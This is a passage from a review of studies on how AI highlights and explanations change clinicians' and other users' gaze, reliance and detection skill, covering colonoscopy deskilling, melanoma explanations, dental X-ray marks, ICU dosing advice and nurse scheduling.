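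Troya's participants found no more polyps with the AI's boxes, probably because they missed so few without them. They watched short videos, most of which contained a polyp. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist may search for ten minutes and find nothing, and has more time to tire or get distracted. The detection rates don't show whether boxes help by drawing endoscopists' eyes to polyps or by persuading them to take a second look.

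Endoscopists' gaze can be recorded during live procedures. In *Measuring gaze patterns during colonoscopy*, Dik, Hooge and colleagues had 10 endoscopists wear a mobile eye tracker for two colonoscopies each. Researchers in the EYE-SIGHT trial also gave endoscopists feedback on their gaze, according to AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*.

Zhu and colleagues have published recordings that allow a first comparison of gaze with and without AI. Their dataset contains 80 segments of live colonoscopies, 43 with AI boxes and 37 without. It also contains recordings of students, nurses and endoscopists watching videos with and without boxes. The live segments are more realistic but harder to compare, because each happens only once and a difference in gaze could come from a cleaner or straighter bowel. Viewers can watch the same video with and without boxes, which removes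 those differences.

Radboud University Medical Center (2022) registered REVEAL, a Dutch study, to measure how AI affects endoscopists' gaze during real colonoscopies. Endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during procedures with and without AI, and the main outcome is how long they looked at each area. The study enrolled 52 participants and finished in November 2024, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026. The study is observational, so its results may also reflect differences between the patients.

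### Finding adenomas without AI after using it

If people search less when they have boxes, they might keep searching less when the boxes are gone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, in which the date determined whether the AI was switched on. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with colonoscopies from AI-free days in the three months after.

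The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Omer Ahmad of University College London called the decline "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a comment quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*

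The study did not measure gaze or anything else about how the endoscopists searched. Several commentators have inferred this from Troya and colleagues' finding that participants moved their eyes less when they had boxes. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, for example, argue that endoscopists with AI end up "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". But Troya's experiment did not test whether months of using boxes shorten eye travel on days without them.

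Reassurance from a missing mark, which seemed to affect mammogram readers, probably doesn't explain the drop either. On AI-free days no box could appear, so endoscopists had no reason to be reassured by its absence. If AI caused the drop, it must have changed how they searched or judged what they saw even when it was switched off.

#### Other explanations for the drop

The endoscopists may have been busier after AI was introduced, which could have made them less thorough with or without it. There were 795 eligible colonoscopies in the three months before AI and 1,382 in the three months after, 734 of them with AI. The researchers left the first 100 at each centre out of the later count so that endoscopists could get used to the system.

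Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as other possible explanations. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

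It is unclear how much the drop harmed patients. Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after, so the missed adenomas may have been mostly less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval ranges from a decrease of about 50% to an increase of about 50%.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, prefer to speak of skill reallocation. They suggest that endoscopists with reliable AI might watch each frame less closely and spend more effort on bringing the whole lining into view. That would be a sensible division of labour until someone switches the AI off. It is also possible to test, because endoscopists should then search the screen less but show more of the lining. The Polish study measured neither.

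In their reply, published with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work hypothesis-generating. They also point out that if using AI makes endoscopists perform worse without it, the control groups in the randomised trials may have done unusually badly, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. They cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points across 20 trials. If every control group had suffered the full Polish drop, 6 of those points would be an artefact. That assumption is extreme, since many endoscopists in those trials may have had little previous experience with AI.

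#### A lasting loss or a temporary habit

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection after endoscopists stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

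| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Their detection rate after they stopped using it, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before they started. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after they stopped using AI, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in that group.

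Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A temporary drop would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The Polish endoscopists averaged 27.6 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They could much more easily have got into the habit of searching a little less.

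The results may also conflict less than they seem. After exposure to AI, the odds that an experienced Norwegian endoscopist found a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with an interval from 11% to 47%. A drop of around 20% is compatible with both studies. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so if the Polish endoscopists mainly missed tiny adenomas, the Norwegian results would barely have reflected the same change.

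## Skin lesions and dental X-rays

Unlike an endoscopist searching for a polyp, a dermatologist looking at a close-up photograph of a mole already has the mole in view, so a highlight can only show which part of it matters for the diagnosis. In a study of 76 dermatologists, diagnoses were slightly more accurate when the AI system outlined a region and named the feature it had detected there. The dermatologists also made more fixations, and two published summaries of the study draw opposite conclusions about effort from this. Dentists with AI support for X-rays spent more time looking at the panels around the image. On average, they switched on the AI's marks long after they had first looked at the decay.

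### What a named feature adds to a heatmap

Suppose a system classifies a mole as melanoma, and a heatmap highlights the lower left part of the mole. A dermatologist who finds something suspicious there will naturally assume that the system responded to it, although it may have responded to something else in the same area. If nothing there looks suspicious, the dermatologist can't tell what the system responded to. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap.

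Their own system outlines a region and names a feature, such as black dots at the edge of the mole. The dermatologist can check that spot for the dots. If there are none, the system has made a mistake, which is a reason to doubt its diagnosis. A heatmap alone contains no claim specific enough to check this way.

To build the system, 14 dermatologists went through 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (benign moles). They picked features from a fixed list and drew around the places where they saw them. The network learned to detect these features, and the system classified a mole as melanoma when it detected at least two melanoma features. The outlines come from a Grad-CAM heatmap for each feature. During training, the researchers penalised the network when a heatmap did not match the dermatologists' drawing. In simplified form, they measured the match like this:

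overlap = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of heatmap + area of drawing)

On new images, the heatmaps had an average overlap of 0.48 with the regions that clinicians marked, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary network. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match.

The consulting dermatologists wanted outlines because coloured heatmaps hid the mole, so they had to switch between two pictures. They also rejected a version that darkened everything outside the outline because it made the rest of the mole harder to assess.

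#### Limits of the check

A dermatologist can check whether the feature is there, but not whether the network's output depends on it. Grad-CAM can highlight areas that did not affect the output, and training rewarded this network for producing heatmaps that highlight the areas dermatologists would expect. An outline in a sensible place is therefore weaker evidence that the network used that area.

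In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave the next version of the system separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that it could also learn from images without drawings. This made the diagnoses more accurate, but the system can now correctly name a feature while basing its diagnosis on something else.

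Dermatologists also often disagree about which features a mole has. In the 2024 study, the features that two clinicians chose for the same mole had an average overlap of only 0.28, about the same as the overlap between a clinician and the system (0.27). One dermatologist may therefore reject an explanation that another would accept.

Named features also work better for melanomas than for nevi. Several signs of a nevus, such as having only one pattern and one colour, concern the whole mole, so no single spot can confirm them. The system's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. A dermatologist can't tell from that label what to look for. When clinicians and the system agreed on melanoma, clinicians trusted it somewhat more if it named the features they had chosen themselves. There was no such effect for nevi.

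### Accuracy and confidence

In the 2025 study, each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images twice, half of which showed melanomas. The first time, they saw each image with only the AI system's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis, an outlined region and a named feature. Webcams tracked the eyes of 51 dermatologists working at their own computers, and the other 25 wore an eye tracker.

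The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. With 16 images, one more correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points, so the gain was less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The explanations always came second, so practice or greater care may have contributed to the gain. The 2024 study of 116 clinicians used the same order, and explanations added almost nothing. Balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the verdict alone and 73.2% with explanations, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

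The 2025 study did not measure confidence. In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their confidence in each diagnosis and their trust in the AI system from 1 to 10. They report that explanations increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. But their average scores rose much less, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from 6.7 to 7.0 for trust.

The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%. The average change is then +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

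More trust is useful only if clinicians can still reject wrong verdicts. In the 2024 study, they accepted 63% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanations and 68% when they did. This increase could be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that naming a feature reliably helps people catch errors.

### Did the explanations reduce effort?

In *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists* (2025), a press release about the 2025 study, the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where the studies' senior author works, says that the explanations reduced effort in difficult cases. RealEye, which makes the webcam software, had concluded the opposite in *When Eye-tracking Meets AI in Dermatology* (2024), a blog post about the same study. It reported that explanations tended to increase cognitive load (mental effort).

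The table gives the results that support both claims, first with the verdict alone and then with explanations. The last row shows how closely the number of fixations was related to image difficulty, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers counted an image as difficult if dermatologists disagreed about the diagnosis.

| Measure | Everyone | Webcam | Dedicated tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
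| Fixations when the dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 → 16.7 | 8.2 → 9.8 | 19.4 → 22.6 |
| Fixations when the dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 → 22.7 | 13.4 → 17.1 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| Correlation between difficulty and fixations | 0.14 → 0.01 | 0.24 → 0.13 | 0.11 → 0.13 |

DKFZ's claim seems to rest on the correlation falling from 0.14 to 0.01, which could happen without any reduction in effort. Suppose dermatologists make 13 fixations on easy images and 17 on difficult ones with the verdict alone, and 18 on both with explanations. The correlation would disappear even though they looked more at the difficult images than before.

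The correlation also persisted in both groups, falling by about half among the webcam users and rising slightly among those with the dedicated tracker. The near-zero correlation for everyone may come from combining the two groups. The dedicated tracker recorded about twice as many fixations as the webcams, and the dermatologists who wore it were more accurate, so they may also have disagreed less. Their images would then have high fixation counts and low difficulty scores, which could cancel out the weak correlation within each group.

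RealEye is right that the number of fixations went up. The explanations probably caused the increase, since people usually need fewer fixations for images they have seen before. The company also says that dermatologists spent the extra time on the highlighted regions, but the published counts don't show where the fixations landed.

So the press release is wrong about what the study found, and the blog post goes too far in equating more fixations with more mental effort. Chanda and colleagues write that the explanations "did not reduce the cognitive load but perhaps redirected it". They did not measure fatigue, although the press release says dermatologists showed significantly less of it.

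### Why people make more fixations

A dermatologist who reads "black dots", finds them and carefully compares them with the rest of the mole makes additional fixations. Another who can't find the dots may make just as many while searching in confusion. A third may make additional fixations just by reading the text, which was not on the screen the first time.

Reading the explanations could account for the whole increase in fixations. One explanation, which included the words "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin", was more than 16 words long. People usually fixate on more than half the words they read, so reading it all would take around ten fixations, but the dermatologists made only about three more per image than before. They presumably skimmed the text or looked less at the mole.

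Among dermatologists recorded with the dedicated eye tracker, those with more experience made far fewer fixations, probably because they recognised the important features faster. A low count can therefore result from expertise as well as carelessness.

Counting fixations separately on the text, the outlined region and the rest of the mole would help distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether the outline made dermatologists neglect the rest of the mole, which the published counts cannot show. However, the webcam recordings may be too imprecise to separate these areas. Winterhalter, Kofler and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Diagnostics in Dentistry*, tested two other low-cost systems on people viewing dental X-rays. A webcam program achieved an average accuracy score of 75%, and an infrared tracker achieved 35%.

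### Dentists with an AI switch

In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Berlin researchers Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) counted dentists' fixations on different parts of the screen. The 22 dentists looked for tooth decay in bitewings, which are X-rays of the upper and lower back teeth. Each dentist viewed 20 images and drew slips of paper to determine which ten came with AI support. The software listed its findings in a panel beside the X-ray. It also marked decay in red and fillings in blue, and dentists could switch these marks on and off.

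The table gives medians for the 349 usable recordings.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 87 s | 109 s |
| Fixations on the X-ray | 177 | 192 |
| Fixations on the panels and controls | 11 | 21 |
| Time looking at the panels and controls | 2.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.32 s | 0.31 s |

Only the differences for the panels and controls were statistically significant. Fixations on the X-ray rose more in absolute terms, but they varied so much between dentists that the rise could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that AI support left the inspection of the X-ray unchanged.

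With AI support, dentists' gaze moved from the list of findings to the X-ray 912 times, or about five times per image. Without it, when the panel was blank, this happened 131 times, or less than once per image. Castner and colleagues think these movements may interrupt the dentists' efficient search, and suggest placing the list and the switch closer to the X-ray. But a dentist who reads a finding and then looks at the tooth is also checking the AI output against the evidence, and Han and colleagues counted the same kind of movement as a sign of checking.

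The design suggestion is reasonable, because moving the list closer to the X-ray would make checking easier in either case. But the study can't show that the current layout tires dentists or makes them miss decay. The researchers didn't measure fatigue or ask dentists what they thought of the software, and they reported diagnostic accuracy in an earlier paper on the same trial. There, dentists found more decay with AI support without raising more false alarms.

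The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers only one version of one product, which the dentists had barely used before. Two of the researchers, Falk Schwendicke and Joachim Krois, co-founded the company that makes the product, as Arsiwala-Scheppach (2022) disclosed in a talk about the trial.

#### Marks that came too late to guide the first look

On average, dentists first switched on the marks after 47 seconds, or 44% of their time on the image, and kept them on for about a quarter of the time. Castner and colleagues conclude that dentists used the AI as a second reviewer. But this was partly due to the procedure, because all dentists were supposed to assess the plain X-ray first. *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection* (Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, 2023) describes that requirement and uses the same recordings to examine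 where on the X-ray the dentists looked.

The dentists first looked at decay after a median of 6.6 seconds with or without AI support, long before the marks usually appeared. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that dentists with AI took about a third as long to look at decay in the enamel. The clearest such difference was for the shallowest decay, where the median fell from 17.1 to 6.7 seconds. That difference is based on just 19 recordings and could be due to chance.

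The zones around the decay were also generous. For the smallest areas, the researchers added a margin of 10 degrees of visual angle, or about 12 centimetres on the screen, which is wider than a tooth. A fixation on a neighbouring tooth could therefore count as a look at the decay.

The marks may have drawn the dentists' gaze to fillings, although the task was to find decay. With AI support, the median number of fixations on teeth with fillings rose from 47 to 68, while the median for teeth with decay stayed at 17. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues suggest that the blue marks on fillings stood out because they were larger than the red marks on decay. They also suggest that AI support left dentists more time to inspect the rest of the image. Fixation counts taken while the marks were on could help test the first explanation.

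Dentists with AI support also searched slightly less systematically. Their gaze moved less often from one tooth to its neighbour and more often to a tooth in the opposite jaw. They may have relied on the software to find the decay, or they may have searched tooth by tooth as usual and then jumped between the software's marks after switching them on. Comparing their gaze before and after they switched on the marks would show which.

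## Intensive care and shift planning: explanations beside the recommendation

The dentists' software listed its findings beside the X-ray, and some decision-support systems put the whole explanation beside the recommendation, where the operator can easily skip it. Studies of intensive-care doctors, hospital shift planners and online volunteers suggest that people look at such explanations, but often too briefly to read them in full. The evidence that the explanations help people catch errors is weak, partly because people had little chance to catch errors in the two hospital studies.

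### Dose advice at the bedside

Nagendran and colleagues had 19 doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a simulated intensive care room. For each patient, the doctor examined the mannequin, the paper chart and the vital signs monitor, then prescribed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A 60-inch screen beside the bed then showed a recommended dose, with an explanation panel in each corner, and the doctor could change the prescription.

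The researchers made up the six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The table describes the panels and gives their gaze ratios.

| Panel | Content | Gaze ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The three past cases that most influenced the system | 6.1 |
| Mortality | The predicted change in the short-term risk of death | 5.3 |
| Comparison of doses | How much better the system rated this dose than the alternatives | 4.2 |
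| Feature importance | The five pieces of patient data that contributed most | 3.3 |

The doctors clearly looked at the panels. Even the least viewed panel drew over three times as much gaze as chance would predict, while the paper chart, which they had to read to understand the case, drew only 1.6 times as much.

Unsafe advice drew more attention to the AI screen, with an average of 962 fixations per scenario compared with 704 for safe advice. The explanation panels averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

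That goes too far, because the study was too small to show whether doctors turned to the explanations when the advice looked wrong. If the panel figures are averages per panel, as they appear to be, the four panels together received about 76 of the 258 additional fixations, or 29%. Given the published confidence intervals, the true difference per panel could be anything from a drop of about 4 fixations to a rise of about 42. If the panels had gained in the same proportion as the whole screen, they would have averaged 103 fixations, which is well within the uncertainty.

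### Whether the explanations could have helped

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors from unsafe advice. The experiment can't establish this, because every doctor saw the explanations in every scenario, so we can't tell how many more would have followed the unsafe advice without them.

The panels also gave doctors no way to recognise the error. For each patient, the researchers used the same four panels with the safe and the unsafe dose. Bayes' rule describes how much a doctor could learn from reading one:

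odds of unsafe advice after reading = odds before reading × P(panel | unsafe) ÷ P(panel | safe)

Since the panels were identical, the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay the same. A doctor could still have noticed that a panel did not fit the dose beside it, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers list the identical panels as a limitation and explain that varying them would have required a much larger experiment.

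#### How little there was to rescue

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part, including the 19 whose eyes the researchers could not track reliably. The doctors said they would stop the AI system from giving the dose in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion as well, they caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations. That left about 6 of the 76 unsafe cases in which an explanation could have prevented a doctor from accepting the dose unchallenged.

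The doctors could spot the unsafe doses easily because they had just worked out their own. After an unsafe recommendation, they did not look back at the chart or monitor more than after a safe one, but they asked for a second opinion more often, in 57% of cases compared with 36%. Festor and colleagues see no sign that the doctors tried to work out why the advice was wrong. But a doctor who has just assessed the patient can reject a dose ten times the sensible one without knowing why the system recommended it.

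Unsafe advice may still have influenced doctors who rejected it. Noradrenaline prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The researchers also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25, because the dose moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The same score means a larger change in dose when the recommendation is further from the doctor's first choice, so an extreme recommendation can do some harm even if the doctor would never follow it completely. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between a doctor's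 influence score and the number of fixations on the AI screen.

#### A comparison with and without explanations

An earlier experiment by the same group did include a condition without explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for patients described on a computer. When doctors saw an AI recommendation, their fluid doses differed from those prescribed without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour. The difference was 85 ml an hour when they also saw a list of the most important patient data. The list made no significant difference to how long they took either, which was 83 seconds per patient with it and 79 without.

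This explanation therefore didn't make the advice more persuasive. The experiment can't show whether the explanation made doctors better at recognising bad advice, because the researchers didn't compare good recommendations with bad ones. Some doctors evidently read the list critically, since they commented that its items made no physiological sense.

#### Less obvious errors

Explanations might help more when bad advice is plausible. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult sepsis cases in which a real system often performed poorly. In 56.3% of decisions, physicians who saw the system's single recommended treatment chose an option that an expert panel rated among the best. Always following the system would have led to such a choice in only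 31.8%. Physicians without advice made such a choice in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly less often than those who saw the recommendation.

The physicians often improved on poor advice by choosing a similar treatment, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drug that raises blood pressure. But they also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. So they did not reliably recognise poor advice, although they often compensated for it. Sivaraman and colleagues did not track the physicians' eyes, so they can't tell whether those who adapted the advice had looked at the patient's data again.

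### Rated usefulness and measured attention

After the simulation, the 19 doctors rated the explanations from 0 to 4. The average was 3.2 for the explanations overall but 1.4 for the training examples. Yet the training examples had the highest gaze ratio of the panels. Doctors who rated a panel as more useful did not look at it more often, and this held for all four panels. Nagendran and colleagues take this as further evidence that researchers should not rely on self-reports alone.

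They are right about that, but the mismatch doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. The training examples contained a lot of text, while the feature importance panel was mostly a graphic. A doctor may spend ten seconds reading about three past patients and find nothing useful, then learn something from a bar chart in one second. The number of fixations reflects both how much work a panel takes to read and how much the doctor values it.

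With 19 people, the correlation between ratings and fixations would have to be at least 0.46 to be statistically significant. A true correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong for this kind of research, would go undetected about four times in ten. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate link.

A high fixation count doesn't guarantee concentration either. The doctors blinked about 24 times a minute when looking at the AI areas and 12 times when looking at the chart, monitor or patient. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have looked at the AI output often but studied the clinical information more closely.

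The 2023 experiment is better evidence against using ratings as a substitute for behaviour. It had more participants and compared ratings with prescriptions, which matter more than fixations. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely than other doctors did. But a useful explanation can persuade a doctor to reject a recommendation, so how closely doctors follow the advice isn't a perfect measure of usefulness.

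### Shift planning: less need to check, or less checking

Shift planners use a large table showing which nurse works when. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 ward managers or assistant managers and 4 nurses at a German hospital used a prototype that suggested changes to such a plan. They decided whether to accept each of six suggestions, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. In one version of the prototype, a short grey line under each suggestion gave the reason, for example "reduction of overstaffing". All participants used both versions, in varying order.

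With explanations, the median share of fixation time on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share on the suggestions, including any explanations, rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. In their results section, Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a reduced need to check the plan by eye. In their discussion, however, they argue that the explanations "*substituted for* rather than supplemented independent verification" and served as reassurance.

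These interpretations have opposite implications. If an explanation reads "reduction of overstaffing", a planner can confirm the problem by checking the number of nurses on that day, which is faster than searching the whole plan for a reason. But a planner could also find the reason plausible and accept the suggestion without looking at the plan.

#### What the times show

As in the textile-fibre study, the share may have fallen simply because the explanations gave people more to look at. The average times allow a rough check of this.

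| Area | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions and any explanations | 28.3 s | 42.3 s |
| List of rule violations | 10.5 s | 15.6 s |
| Shift plan | 123.7 s | 103.8 s |
| All three | 162.5 s | 161.7 s |

By these averages, the plan's share of looking time fell from 76% to 64%. If planners had looked at the plan for as long as before and only spent extra time on the other two areas, its share would still have fallen to 68%. So two-thirds of the drop could have occurred without planners checking the plan any less.

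The remaining third comes from planners spending 20 seconds less on the plan. That is a substantial reduction, but individual times varied so much that the researchers found no reliable change in the absolute times. It is therefore not certain that planners looked at the plan less, let alone that they checked it less carefully.

#### What the decisions show

Participants accepted an average of 4.44 of the six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence barely changed, from 5.69 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. If the explanations had reassured people into accepting suggestions, acceptance should have risen more, so these results are slight evidence against the idea that explanations make people check less. But participants already accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions without explanations, and a small increase would be easy to miss with only 16 participants.

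The performance data are not enough to answer the question, because the researchers did not score whether planners were right to accept each suggestion. Two groups of planners could each accept 4.5 suggestions, one after careful checking and the other at random. To tell such groups apart, researchers would have to include some bad suggestions and count how often planners accepted them with and without an explanation.

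They could also measure gaze on the relevant part of the plan instead of the whole table. To check whether a nurse can have Saturday off, a planner needs to look at that nurse's row and Saturday's column. If planners with explanations still looked there but spent less time elsewhere, the explanations made checking more efficient. If they skipped that row and column too, they were checking less.

A planner who reads the explanation carefully may still not find out what is wrong with a suggestion. The software gives each plan a penalty for understaffing, overstaffing and broken rules, then searches for changes that lower the total. The explanation shows which part of the penalty the change reduces most. This explanation can be accurate even when the suggestion is bad for a reason the penalty does not include, for example because the nurse had asked to work that day. Participants pointed out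 that the system did not take such wishes into account.

Most participants liked the explanations, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, although average acceptance hardly changed. Three others did not notice the explanations.

### Explanations that lead back to the evidence

An explanation can also increase checking, as Han and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Their 56 participants, from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether each X-ray showed fluid around the lungs. The AI recommendation was wrong in 6 of the 24 cases. Half of the participants could click a button to open a card that named a region and the visual signs to look for there. The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or additional diagnosis.

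When the AI recommendation was wrong, participants with access to the card moved their gaze between the recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3), but they took longer overall, so the share of their time spent on it did not change significantly. In the scheduling study, by contrast, the share fell but the change in absolute time was uncertain.

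Participants with the card correctly rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for those without it, a difference of about nine decisions out of 168 in each group. Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. Looking back at the X-ray more often can help people notice an error, but only if they recognise what the X-ray shows.

People given a written explanation may feel less need to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two source documents on the same screen. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but still turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. In earlier research cited in the paper, the sources were behind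 external links, and people clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time.

An explanation that conflicts with the evidence can also help people notice an error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that such conflicts made people think more critically about the AI output, even when the explanation agreed with the verdict. People can only notice such a conflict if they look at both the explanation and the evidence.

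### Explanations that go unread

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare different forms of explanation, assuming that participants would read all of them in detail. Their results showed that this assumption was wrong, so they instead examined when people engaged with the explanations.

The analysis covered 283 online participants, who judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, a participant studied a table of data, made a first choice, saw the AI suggestion and then made a final choice. Eleven of the 15 suggestions were right. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw the most important data highlighted in colour in the table, shown in a bar chart or described in a text.

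The researchers did not track eye movements, so they measured engagement by the time between the suggestion and the final choice. This was under five seconds in 44.8% of cases. The median was 5.9 seconds, although the published example of a text explanation has more than 250 words, which would take about a minute to read. People took about four times as long with a text explanation as with none, about three times as long with a bar chart and nearly twice as long with highlights.

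The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, asking participants to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI suggestion. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow the instruction. This figure probably overestimates how many people leave explanations unread, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI system agreed. Some participants may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

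#### When people took longer

When the AI suggestion agreed with their first choice, participants took about half as long over their final choice as when it did not. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people read explanations closely only when they have a reason to question the suggestion. The intensive-care doctors' additional fixations on unsafe doses fit this, although they seem to have directed most of these at the dose itself rather than the explanation.

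Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds, so quick decisions weren't necessarily careless. The difference doesn't show that thinking for longer led to worse choices, because people probably decided fastest in the easy cases.

Spending longer on an explanation didn't reliably help people tell good suggestions from bad ones either. When the AI's suggestion contradicted their first choice, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. But participants with no AI experience who saw text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The texts seem to have persuaded them almost regardless of correctness. Participants with AI experience distinguished better, switching 51.1% of the time when the suggestion was right and 36.9% when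 it was wrong.

Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% for participants' first choices to 72.3% for their final ones. Always following the AI's suggestions would have given 73% accuracy, so on average the participants' own judgement did not improve on them.

#### The errors that agreement hides

Skipping the explanation when the AI system agrees saves time, but both the person and the system may be wrong. The accuracy figures give an idea of how often this could happen. If a person is right 65.5% of the time, the system is right 73% of the time and their errors are independent, then:

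- both are right in 0.655 × 0.73 ≈ 48% of cases
- both are wrong in 0.345 × 0.27 ≈ 9% of cases

They therefore agree in 57% of cases, and about one agreement in six is wrong. In practice the proportion of wrong agreements is probably higher, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases difficult. The participants almost never corrected such errors. In 0.68% of cases, they abandoned a first choice that the AI system had supported.

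## Designing highlights: accuracy, form, threshold and timing

Designers can choose what a highlight looks like, which findings it marks and when it appears. In a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, Müller concluded that the operator's task and the correctness of the AI output usually matter more than the method that produces the highlight. In 47 of these studies, researchers compared people's performance with and without the maps. Of those studies, 55.3% showed some benefit, 29.8% some harm and 70.2% some null effect.

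The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. If maps improved accuracy overall but reduced it for one type of image, the study counts under both benefits and costs. The percentages show how often each outcome occurred, but not how large it was.

### Why the task matters more than the method

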